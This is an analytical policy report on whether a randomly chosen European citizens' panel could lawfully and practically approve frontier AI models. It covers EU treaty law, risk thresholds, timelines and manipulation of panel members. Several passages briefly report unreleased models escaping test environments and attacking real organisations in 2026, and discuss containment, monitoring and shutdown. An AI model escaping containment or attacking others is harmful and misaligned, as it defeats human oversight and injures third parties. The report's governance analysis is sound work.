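The European Commission argues in its *General FAQ* that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for other people, or affects people's rights in the EU. But the guidelines that the FAQ summarises are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's promise to judge each case separately did not provide enough legal certainty.

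A second argument relies on the duty to assess risks from a model's development as well as its release. If a company later sells the model in Europe, it is hard to see how it could fulfil this duty without looking at what happened during testing. The argument is much weaker for a model the company never sells.

The third relies on an exception to the exemption. The Act does cover "testing in real world conditions", and an AI agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well, because nobody at OpenAI intended to test a model on Hugging Face. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an agent escapes. That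 is a sensible view of what the law ought to achieve, but a court would also have to consider the Act's wording.

Pistillo, who works for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, concludes that the Act covers internal use unless a company developed and used the system solely for scientific research. His case is stronger for complete AI systems than for the models inside them, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union" but has no such wording for general-purpose models. Apollo Research acknowledges this uncertainty and accepts that training and experiments before any kind of deployment fall outside the Act.

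The law probably applies before release to models that a company later sells in Europe or already relies on for its services there. It doesn't clearly cover a model that stays in the laboratory, where the greatest danger may arise. Lagodinsky says the Act would need updating if the exemption is that broad. Lawmakers would have to rewrite the exemption before a panel could approve training.

### Could the EU require approval at all?

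The EU already requires approval for some products. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the EU, for example, must get permission from the Commission, which decides after the European Medicines Agency gives a scientific opinion.

The AI Act is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the EU's internal market. In 2005 the Court of Justice upheld a system, based on the same power, of central EU approval for smoke flavourings in food. Parliament and Council could therefore very probably pass an ordinary law requiring approval to release a frontier model, without changing the treaties.

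A requirement to get approval for training or internal use would be easier to challenge. In 2000 the Court struck down a ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did too little to help the internal market work. A company could argue that a model it doesn't sell has nothing to do with the market. The EU could reply that 27 different national licensing laws would divide the market, and that a model in training is usually a future product. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has ruled on them.

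### What the treaties say about citizens

If the EU did create an approval step, it would then have to work out how much of the decision it could give to a panel. Articles 10 and 11 of the Treaty on European Union deal with democracy, but neither mentions groups chosen by lot.

Under Article 10, the EU is "founded on representative democracy". Citizens are represented directly in the Parliament and through their governments in the Council. The article also gives every citizen the right to take part in the EU's democratic life, but does not specify how.

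Article 11 gives citizens ways to express their views but leaves decisions to the EU institutions. The institutions must let citizens and associations make their views known and discuss them publicly, and the Commission must consult widely. A million citizens from a significant number of countries can also use a European citizens' initiative to invite the Commission to propose a law.

The Court confirmed this in 2019 in a case about One of Us, an initiative against EU funding for activities that destroy human embryos. About 1.7 million people had signed it, but the Commission refused to propose a law, and the Court upheld the refusal. The Commission had to consider the initiative and explain its answer, but it did not have to act on it. A recommendation from a panel of 200 people therefore cannot oblige the Commission to act under the same article either.

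Article 17 also requires the Commission to be "completely independent" and bars its members from taking instructions from any government, institution or other body. Commissioners could choose to agree with a panel every time, but a law requiring them to carry out its decisions would be hard to reconcile with this article.

### How much discretion the EU can hand over

The EU often gives tasks to specialised agencies, and the Court has set limits on this. The leading case dates from 1958. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices by charging steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won.

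The Court ruled that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive tasks if it sets objective criteria and can strictly review how the other body applies them. It may not delegate wide discretion to make policy, because the other body's choices would then replace the authority's, transferring responsibility to a body that the treaties had not made responsible.

The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014. EU law allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because ESMA could act only if there was a threat to financial markets or stability and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA also had to consult others and review its bans regularly, and courts could check its decisions.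 The Court also took into account that ESMA was a public body created by EU law, unlike the two bodies in the Meroni case.

Under these rulings, a law that gave a panel binding power over AI would have to state exactly when the panel could object, for example when tests showed that a model raised the likelihood of a certain attack by more than a fixed amount. But experts could apply such a rule better than citizens could. Citizens would be more useful for deciding what the limit should be, but setting that limit is the kind of open political choice that the EU may not delegate.

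A 2024 ruling suggests a way round part of the problem. When a large bank is failing, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board draws up a plan for it, which the Commission must then endorse or object to. After the rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Court held that only the Commission's endorsement had made the plan binding. A panel could similarly prepare a decision that had no legal force until the Commission adopted it, as long as the Commission was free to refuse.

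### Four possible arrangements

The table compares four ways of giving a panel influence, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Arrangement | Legal route | Treaty change? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a risk threshold | The Commission convenes a panel and uses its answer in the Code of Practice or a new proposal | No | Low |
| Advice with a duty to answer publicly | A promise by the Commission, an agreement between the institutions, or an amendment to the AI Act | No | Low to moderate |
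| An objection that triggers a vote | New rules of procedure for votes on general rules; an amended AI Act for votes on single models | Not for general rules; doubtful if Parliament is to decide on single models | Moderate to high |
| A binding veto | A treaty amendment, followed by a new law | Almost certainly | Very high |

#### Advice on a risk threshold

The Commission could already ask a panel how much added risk a frontier model should be allowed to create. Its nine panels since 2022 show that it needs no new law to do this. It could then use the answer in the next revision of the Code of Practice, which would give companies that have signed the code a public standard for "acceptable" risk in place of their own.

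Making the limit compulsory is harder. The Commission can change the computing threshold that decides which models count as posing systemic risk, but it cannot use this power to decide how much risk is tolerable. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court held that the legislature cannot delegate essential political choices. Setting a maximum level of risk for society looks like such a choice, so Parliament and Council would probably have to write it into the Act themselves, though they could ask a panel for advice first.

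#### Advice with a duty to answer

The Commission could promise to answer each recommendation, as it has partly done at its feedback events, but a later Commission could drop the promise. An agreement with Parliament and Council would last longer. An amendment to the AI Act would be strongest, because a court could then enforce the duty to answer.

EU law has good precedents for such a duty. The Commission must answer a successful citizens' initiative within six months and give its reasons. It must also explain in detail why it wants to depart from the medicines agency's opinion on a medicine. A law could similarly require the Commission to consult a panel before deciding on a model and to publish its reasons if it disagreed. If the Commission didn't consult the panel or give proper reasons, a company or another party with the right to sue could ask the Court to annul the decision. The Court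 would not annul it merely because the Commission had disagreed with the panel.

This is well within settled law, as long as the Commission keeps the final decision. It would also give panel members the reasons they asked for in their 2022 open letters.

#### An objection that triggers a vote

The legal rules depend on what politicians would be voting on. When the Commission changes the computing threshold, for instance, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the deadline by another three. Parliament can block the change with a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council can block it with a qualified majority. Each sets its own rules of procedure, so either could require a vote whenever a panel objects. This would not need a new law, and politicians would still make the decision.

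A vote on a single model is more difficult, because the treaties normally give the job of applying a law to one company to the Commission or, in specific and justified cases, to the Council. The rules on failing banks already allow the Council to object to a rescue plan in some circumstances, so a law could probably let the Council vote on a model after a panel had objected. Parliament has no comparable role in individual decisions. It can pass a resolution at any time, and a panel's objection could trigger one, but the Commission would not have to obey it. If a law gave Parliament a binding vote on each model, a court might strike it down.

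This also affects the idea that a panel's decision could take effect unless Parliament rejected it. If Parliament did nothing, the panel's own decision would bind the company, and the objection from the Meroni case would apply again. A safer design would require the Commission to adopt the decision explicitly.

#### A binding veto

A veto would let a panel forbid a release even if the Commission, Parliament and Council all wanted to permit it. Such a power conflicts with the limits on delegation, and with the Commission's independence if the Commission had to carry out the panel's decision. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 10, because people who represent neither voters nor governments would make the final decision.

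Supporters could try to build on the ESMA case. Parliament and Council would set up the panel as a permanent EU body, give it a narrow question with fixed criteria, and let companies appeal to the Court. That might be lawful without treaty change, but nobody has tested it. The Court upheld ESMA's powers partly because ESMA had technical expertise, which a citizens' panel lacks. The panel would also only be checking test results against a limit set by others.

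The panel would have to give reasons even for a narrow veto. A company that the EU refuses has a right to know why and to have a court check the explanation. But 200 people may vote no for different reasons, and a secret ballot doesn't record them. The panel would therefore have to agree on both a result and a written explanation that could stand up in court.

Judging by existing case law, a veto based on the panel's own view of acceptable risk would need treaty change. Governments have been unwilling to start that process, even for the Conference's much milder reforms.

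The Commission could try to avoid this by promising to follow a panel's decisions. That promise might hold politically for years, but it would be legally fragile because the Commission must use its own judgement in each case. If it refused a model only because a panel had told it to, the company would have a good chance of getting the refusal annulled.

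## Could a European panel judge a frontier AI system in time?

A European panel probably couldn't judge frontier models one at a time. A panel on the 2021–2022 timetable would need four to seven months to reach a verdict, and Google alone released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. A panel that set a limit on risk in advance could keep up if specialists could tell whether a model met the limit, but they can't yet do this reliably for some of the most serious risks.

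### What people have proposed

Several writers want citizens chosen by lot to help set the rules for AI, but no one seems to have published a plan for a European panel to approve or refuse AI systems. The closest proposal is the safety jury in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, but its powers are unclear.

The most detailed scheme is an American one, proposed by Frazier (2026) in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. A council of 100 people, chosen at random for two-year terms, would spend three months learning about AI before starting work. They would then select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values and rules developers train a model to follow. Candidate constitutions would come from AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would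 test how models trained on each constitution behave. It could also call the council back if AI capabilities outgrew one of the constitutions.

A company that rejected all three constitutions could still release its models, but it would lose access to federal contracts that required one of them. Frazier's council would therefore influence companies through the government's buying power, without being able to forbid anything.

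Other proposals are less developed. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing British assembly on AI and society. *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, a petition to the UK government listed on Parallel Parliament, would go further by requiring the government to carry out the assembly's recommendations, including those on safety standards. AIRA, a proposed global regulator, would have citizens chosen by lot write the rules for AI companies. Because it would be a nonprofit, its authority would presumably depend on companies accepting it voluntarily.

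Ovadya and colleagues think the case for democratic control is stronger when a decision seriously affects third parties who can't easily opt out. One of their examples is choosing the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. Setting that general standard is a separate job from judging whether a particular model meets it.

### Setting a limit and testing a model against it

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) bases a certification scheme on this separation. An authority first sets the highest failure rate it will accept and the conditions in which the system must meet that limit. Engineers then run a statistical test that gives an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than the limit.

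Levy and Perl compare the limit to a speed limit, which doesn't make every driver safe but reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for mobility. In their example of a car's automatic braking system, they borrow from aviation a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They want the authority to choose the limit publicly and in a way it can defend to the people affected, but they don't say how. The authority could use a citizens' panel to do this.

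Ordinary people can discuss such limits without being engineers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Panel members can argue about whether those figures are too strict, or whether AI deserves stricter ones.

As well as a number, a panel should set a fixed baseline for measuring added risk, and preferably a cap on total risk. AI companies often measure the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, which may be human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that shifting baselines can hide a growing total. If every model may add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, ten models could add ten points without any of them breaking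 the rule.

Members would also have to decide how to treat uncertain estimates. Suppose the limit is one percentage point, and evaluators estimate that a model adds 0.4 points but could add anywhere from 0.1 to 2. The model would pass if the panel used the best estimate but fail if it used the upper bound. Levy and Perl use the upper bound, but the choice depends on how cautious the panel wants to be, and it could decide that before anybody knew which company would benefit.

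#### Can anyone measure the risk?

Levy and Perl's test would be hard to apply to frontier AI. It measures how often a system fails by accident and excludes deliberate attacks, but misuse is one of the main fears about frontier models. Showing that failures are rare also takes an enormous number of tests. Under their formula, engineers who see no failures need about 23,000 tests to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100, and more than two billion billion to be equally confident that it is below one in a billion.

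Small changes to a prompt's format can also alter how a model behaves. Levy and Perl cite research in which such changes made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

Experts share these doubts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

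| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should have input | 1.43 |
| The public should have input | 0.66 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether models exceed thresholds | 1.28 |
| A lack of reliable methods for estimating risk is a challenge | 1.23 |
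| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out release | 0.00 |

The experts were neutral on automatic refusal mainly because they did not trust current estimates of risk. This is a serious problem for any panel that sets a risk limit, because the limit has no effect unless someone can estimate the risk well enough to apply it.

The survey's "stakeholders" were governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, not citizens chosen by lot. Support for public input was fairly weak, and some respondents worried that people lack the technical knowledge to contribute. But this worry applies much more to testing a model than to deciding how much risk is tolerable. Companies do not seem to have asked the public about tolerable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer zero for consultation because it found no evidence that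 the developer had asked the public or regulators what risk was acceptable.

A panel could therefore do the first job but not the second. To judge even one borderline model, members would need evaluators to tell them in plain language how likely each kind of harm was, how uncertain the estimate was, what the evaluators had not tested and where they disagreed. Members would also need to know what Europeans would lose if the model stayed off the market. Evaluators rarely estimate that loss, and the developer has an interest in exaggerating it.

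### What citizens' panels on AI have done

No citizens' panel seems to have ruled on a specific AI model. A few have discussed AI in general, and the Belgian panel of 2024 is the best documented. Its 60 members discussed how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers asked for a vision rather than detailed recommendations, because technical advice might soon be out of date. They also left out how AI works, because they considered the members' expertise "social and human, not technological" (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, 2024).

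One of the panel's nine key messages was that to look at an AI system critically, people need to know where its data comes from and how developers train it. The members also complained that citizens hear little about AI given how fast companies introduce it.

In their other messages, they demanded that people, not just software, be involved throughout important decisions such as medical diagnoses and loans. They were surprised that the AI Act treated deepfakes as low risk and asked for it to treat them as high risk. They also suggested that the EU should be able to inspect training data and force companies to withdraw systems that broke European rules.

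Members made these demands even though they had become much more positive about AI. They trusted it more and were less inclined to see it as a threat to employment, with the average score falling from 2.9 to 1.5 out of 5. Yet they warned of unemployment and lost pay in their final text. People who come to trust AI may therefore still want strict rules for it, and a panel of them would not necessarily approve a risky model. The organisers had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the panel itself changed members' views.

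The panel adopted all nine messages almost unanimously. One member abstained from the message on human involvement because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate. Others doubted whether the panel knew enough to say anything definite about AI and the economic system. Such doubts do little harm when a panel is writing a general vision, but they could be decisive when it is judging whether to release an AI system, so members would need a way to ask for more evidence as well as to vote yes or no.

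In the United States, 40 residents from 21 states met by video over eight days for a public assembly on high-risk AI. *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, calls it the country's first national assembly on governing the technology. For a 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. The organisers also surveyed the region's population beforehand, according to the EPFL AI Center, a research centre at a Swiss technical university. An approval panel would need a similar survey to set its quotas on attitudes.

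### One release on the 2021–2022 timetable

Suppose a developer had asked the EU for permission to release a model on 1 August 2026, and the EU had convened a panel that followed the Conference's timetable. The table compares the panel's progress with some of that autumn's releases. The dates come from Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, all from 2026.

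| Date | What the panel would be doing | What AI developers did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Recruiters phone people across the EU | |
| Mid-September | Members meet for the first time | |
| Late October | Members wait for their second session | Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users |
| November | Members hear experts and discuss the evidence | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon |
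| December | The panel votes, at the earliest | |
| Late February 2027 | The panel votes, at the latest | |

Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Before the panel could vote, three companies would have released at least six more models. If each had needed its own panel of 200, the EU would have had to recruit at least 1,200 people in one autumn. That is more people than took part in the Commission's first eight panels, which were spread over about three and a half years.

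Covid delayed the last sessions of the 2021–2022 panels, so their late date is a somewhat unfair measure of how fast a panel can work. A smaller panel can also work faster. The Belgian organisers sent their invitations on 9 January 2024, and members approved the final text on 21 April, less than 15 weeks later. But the organisers recruited in only one country and needed far fewer languages. The Commission's latest panel took six months from the start of door-to-door recruitment to the final recommendations.

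Recruiting and training members in advance would save most of this time. With two weeks' notice and three weekend sessions two weeks apart, a panel could decide in about six weeks. But such short notice caused problems on the food waste panel, and the EU would still need a panel for every model.

A delay of several months would not by itself rule out using a panel. The EU could require companies to wait, and people who want AI development to slow down would welcome that. But the panel's verdict might be out of date when it arrived, because developers revise their models. Levy and Perl would require a new test after every material update. The panel would have to either start again or approve a version it had never examined. Meanwhile, people outside Europe could be using the model, and its developer could be using it internally to build the next one.

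The Belgian members might have disliked the wait, because they wanted the EU to make decisions about AI more quickly and advised against lengthy processes such as expert committees.

### A limit set once a year

Now suppose a standing panel had met in autumn 2025 to set limits for 2026, effective from 1 January. The developer would have known the limits seven months before it applied. Evaluators could have started testing on 1 August, and the developer would have waited only for their results and an official decision. The same limits would have covered all the models released that autumn, with one panel instead of six or more.

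By December 2026 the members' decision would have been about a year old. Its age would matter less if they had limited harm, such as the added yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 people, because that kind of limit doesn't become obsolete as models improve. A maximum score on a biology test, or another limit on capability, can be out of date within months because developers may find other ways to reach the same dangerous result.

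The panel would therefore do better to set limits on harm and let specialists turn them into tests, which they could revise during the year. The experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues gave moderate support (0.54) to deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds in this way. But the conversion involves judgement as well as technical work, because specialists have to assume how skilled attackers are, how many will try and how well other defences work. A company could weaken the limit without changing the number by arguing for optimistic assumptions. Specialists should publish their assumptions, and the panel should review them each year.

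Some risks would need a decision before the next scheduled meeting, so Frazier's proposal lets the government's evaluators recall the council. Ovadya and colleagues similarly suggest that a democratic decision could bind for a fixed period or until a certain event, such as a model passing a particular benchmark. An EU panel could meet again if evaluators found a kind of harm that its limits did not cover, or if a model's result fell so close to a limit that the outcome depended on disputed assumptions. Its members would already have studied the subject, so they could decide faster than newcomers.

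The drawback is that citizens would rarely vote on an actual model. Most Europeans would see an official approve or refuse it and might never learn that a panel had set the standard. The arrangement also works only as well as the tests. If evaluators can't tell whether a model adds 0.1 or 10 percentage points of risk, they can't tell whether it meets a limit of one point.

### Secret evidence

The most important evidence about a dangerous model may be unsafe to share. A report on whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon might include the prompts that got it to help. Other files could reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* raises this problem for assemblies that investigate technical incidents, and the problem applies equally to approving a model. On a European panel, the 200 members would need access, and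 so would the facilitators, interpreters and translators.

Evaluators could give members their conclusions and leave out the methods. Members would then have to trust the summary, which is uncomfortable if the developer helped decide what to leave out. Perhaps ten members, drawn by lot, could read the full file under a duty of secrecy and tell the others whether the summary was fair. They would need help from independent specialists, since most couldn't judge a technical report alone. The other 190 would still have to rely on someone else's judgment, but it would come from people with no stake in the result.

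Setting a yearly limit on the added risk of an attack largely avoids the problem, because members can decide how much risk is tolerable without learning how to carry out an attack.

### Persuading 200 people

A small panel is tempting to influence because changing a few votes can change its decision. Suppose a release needs 70% support, all 200 members vote and 130 favour it. The developer would need to persuade only ten more members. To move public opinion by the same five percentage points, it would have to persuade more than 22 million Europeans. Campaigners, rival companies and foreign governments could try to influence members in the same way to block a release.

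AI makes it easier to influence panel members. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that AI allows deception and persuasion on a large scale. An organisation that knew who the members were could send each of them different arguments, in their own language, based on what they had posted online. It might not even have to contact them, because many members would probably ask a chatbot about the case between sessions, and that chatbot could belong to the company whose model they were judging.

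The organisers could keep members' names secret until after the vote, shorten the gaps between sessions and require members to report any approach. They can't realistically stop members from using chatbots at home, but they could warn them about the conflict of interest and offer a tool that an independent body has checked.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* goes further by proposing that members use open-source AI assistants to translate evidence, find counter-arguments and simulate what might happen. This could help people who struggle with technical documents, but an assistant that chooses the counter-arguments also influences the decision. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared the values of 25 frontier models with those of people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and the models tended to narrow the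 range of moral views. A panel chosen for its diversity shouldn't rely on one of these models to summarise what its members think.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that AI should support deliberation, not make decisions, and endorses the view that language models should be kept at a distance from formal democratic procedures. A vote with legal consequences is such a procedure, so using AI to translate and search documents is easier to justify than using it to draft the panel's reasons.

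### Dependence on a few evaluators

Members of the 2021–2022 panels seldom referred to what experts had told them. Members of an approval panel might instead rely on experts too much, because they would have little personal experience with which to question a technical report. If one team of evaluators both tested the model and explained the results, the panel would probably adopt that team's opinion.

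The evaluators might not be independent either. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set had the second-highest agreement score of the 98 statements (1.54). Respondents also worried that companies would play down risks (1.44). Outside evaluators avoid this conflict if the company doesn't pay them, but they still depend on it for access to the model.

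The EU could make access to the model a condition of approval and pay two teams to test each model separately. The teams would then question each other in front of the panel's members. Members could have more confidence in a result both teams reached, and could ask which assumption was behind any disagreement. This would cost more and might be hard to staff, because few people can test frontier models and many of them work for the companies that build them.

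### Models that nobody has released

A panel that ruled only on releases would have had no say over the unreleased models that escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations in 2026. A company can also use a model internally for months before asking the panel to approve it. By then, the company has a strong financial reason to push for approval, and some of the risks have already passed or caused harm.

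Making the decision before training would deal with this, but members would have to judge the developer's plans and a forecast of what the model might be able to do, because the model wouldn't exist yet. The experts in the survey strongly supported evaluating systems against thresholds before release (1.46) but were close to neutral on doing so before training (0.46).

General rules are again more practical. A standing panel could decide how much risk of a model escaping it would accept during training and internal use, and specialists could turn this into requirements for containment, monitoring and the power to shut a model down. Inspectors could check these before and during a training run without waiting for the panel to meet. Inspectors would need access to the developer's premises or systems, which are often outside Europe, and the AI Act would have to cover models that never reach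 the European market.

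## What does a European panel add to a national one, and what does it lack?

A European panel would represent more people than any national panel could, and it would have a much larger market behind it. But it would leave out about 17 of every 18 people whom a globally dangerous model could harm, and the EU has little control over how companies train such models.

A European panel would represent about 450 million people, more than five times as many as a panel in Germany, the EU's largest member, which has about 83 million. That is 5.6% of the world's 8 billion people, compared with 1% for Germany, so a European panel would still leave out most of the world.

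### Three levels compared

| | One country | The EU | The world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's people | 1% for Germany, 4% for the United States | 5.6% | 100% |
| Law behind the panel | National law, which EU law limits in member states | EU law, within the limits of the treaties | None |
| Hold over developers | Strongest in the United States and China | Access to a large market, but few developers | Reputation, or promises from companies |
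| Languages | Usually between one and four | 24 official languages | Hundreds, with English as the bridge in 2021 |
| Cost | £0.94 million for Scotland's assembly | Travel, hotels and interpreters for people from 27 countries | Nearly $1 million for an online assembly in 2021 |
| Record | Some recommendations became law, as in Ireland | 13 panels, none of which clearly reversed a policy | Two assemblies on climate, with little sign of influence |

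National panels have the best record, because a government that likes the result can pass a law or hold a referendum. But an EU country would have less freedom to act if its panel wanted to forbid an AI release, because the AI Act sets common rules, partly to stop member states from adding their own restrictions on the sale of AI systems. A German panel might therefore have to persuade EU institutions too, which is a good argument for holding a European panel.

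An American panel would represent fewer people than a European one, but most of the leading developers train their models under American law. Congress could give such a panel power over that training, which no European panel could have.

Cost is unlikely to decide the choice between a national and a European panel. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* puts the final bill at £0.938 million, after Covid had cut the number of in-person meetings from six to four. The global assembly of 2021 kept costs down by meeting online. Its budget was nearly $1 million, or just under $10,000 for each of its 100 members, according to e-mc2.gr's *Global citizens' assembly to be chosen for UN climate talks*. A European panel that meets in person costs more, but even several million euros would be small compared with the revenue a frontier model can generate.

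### Those affected and those bound

Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a decision the "boundary problem". Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* identifies two leading answers. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone it binds. A third, less popular answer would limit the decision to people with shared national, social or cultural ties, which would favour national panels over European ones.

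Suppose a European panel permits a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. An epidemic would spread beyond the EU, so under the all-affected principle, people in India and Brazil should have had a say. If an American company already sells the model at home, European approval adds little to their risk, because an attacker can use it there. But if the developer is European, or is waiting for approval before publishing the model's weights, the panel's decision could expose everyone.

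Under the all-subjected principle, Europeans could give this permission alone, because it imposes no legal duty on anybody elsewhere. That standard seems too weak, because it would allow 450 million people to expose 7.5 billion others to a catastrophe without asking them.

A refusal suits a European panel better under both principles. It binds companies that want to sell in the EU, and it mainly affects Europeans who would have used the model. The developer's American staff have no seat on the panel, but exporters routinely have to follow the rules of the countries they sell to.

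Refusing a European model can still affect outsiders, such as doctors in Kenya who would have used it. Bengtson (2021), in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, asks whether the all-affected principle should treat people who gain from a decision differently from people who lose by it. If gains count as much as harms, those doctors also have a claim to a say, and forbidding the model needs outside consent almost as much as permitting it does.

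The panels also fell short of the all-subjected principle inside Europe. Nearly 30 million people who live in the EU are not citizens of any member state. They have to obey EU law, but the 2021 rules barred them from the panels. On a panel of 200 drawn in proportion to population, they would fill about 13 seats.

The all-affected principle is hard to apply because organisers must choose a panel's members before anyone knows what they will decide or whom the decision will affect. The philosopher Robert Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading, but that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of setting boundaries. Almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so the principle would nearly always require a global panel.

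In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller finds neither principle satisfactory and argues that we have to settle three things together: where a decision applies, who makes it, and which issues are on the agenda. *Proximity Principle Adieu* separates these questions. It treats both principles as rules about who may vote, and leaves it to other principles to determine whether a vote is the right way to settle the matter.

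Miller's approach is more useful for designing a panel, because organisers can narrow the question until it fits the people they can recruit. Europeans can reasonably decide what companies may sell in Europe, but they have a much weaker claim to decide alone whether a European company may publish a model's weights, since anyone in the world could then download them.

### What access to the European market can achieve

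Because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, the EU's main power over them is control of their access to European customers. Companies have responded to European rules in different ways, and the recent evidence is mostly about consumer products.

In June 2026 Apple said it would not release Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology platforms give rivals access on equal terms. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Apple complained that it would have to give rival assistants direct access to user data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual launch over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the law prevented the launch, and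 that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption.

This was the second time Apple had delayed its AI features in Europe (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The launch was still blocked after Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke to Henna Virkkunen of the Commission on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In August, Apple and the Commission still disagreed about who was responsible (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*).

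The dispute over Siri AI shows that a large company may give up part of the European market, at least for a while, rather than accept a rule it dislikes. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* says that Europeans would still get the assistant on Macs, so a company can also withdraw from only the part of the market where the rule applies. However, Siri AI is not a frontier model, and the dispute was about competition, not safety.

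Meta's Llama models are a closer parallel. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-processing versions from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. It still published the weights online, under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. This kept the models out of lawful European products but did not protect Europeans from anyone who misused the models.

Companies sometimes change a product instead. Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, reached the United Kingdom in November 2026. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reports that Meta first revised its terms of use in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, though the regulator did not detail the changes. Bambridge's *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (2026) reports a comparison of the small print, which found that British users now have far more protection than American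 ones if the agent makes a mistake.

*Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) reports that Meta launched Muse in the EU in December, after launching it in Canada and the United States. Meta may have needed the extra time to comply with EU law, but the order of the launches doesn't establish that.

A single country can therefore win changes, as Italy also did in 2023. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month, until OpenAI added privacy information and age checks. A company can easily change its terms of use and privacy notices for one country, but retraining a model is expensive, and a company would be more likely to do it for a market of 450 million people than for one of 60 million.

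Retraining a model to meet a European panel's requirements could also benefit people outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" to describe how companies often follow EU rules worldwide because making a separate product for Europe costs too much. This is more likely if a panel requires changes to the model itself than if it requires a filter that a company can switch on only for European users.

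How much leverage a panel needs depends on its decision. It needs very little to keep a product off the European market, because a company that stays away has done what the panel wanted. It can make a company train a safer model only if the company values European customers more than the cost of the change. Neither decision would stop the company from using the original model elsewhere, and a strict ban might encourage developers to move work out of Europe.

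### Panels for the whole world

A global panel comes closest to satisfying the all-affected principle. Organisers have held two on climate, which show that it is possible to recruit such a group but very hard to give it influence.

#### The Global Assembly of 2021

Organisers of the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis used NASA data on population density to pick 100 points around the world by lottery, according to Carnegie Endowment (2023). A local organisation near each point then recruited candidates, so the organisers didn't need population registers, which many countries don't have.

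The resulting membership was very different from that of any European panel. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, says that 60% of the members came from Asia and 17% from Africa, and that 70% lived on $10 a day or less. If seats were allocated by current world population, people from the EU would get five or six of the 100.

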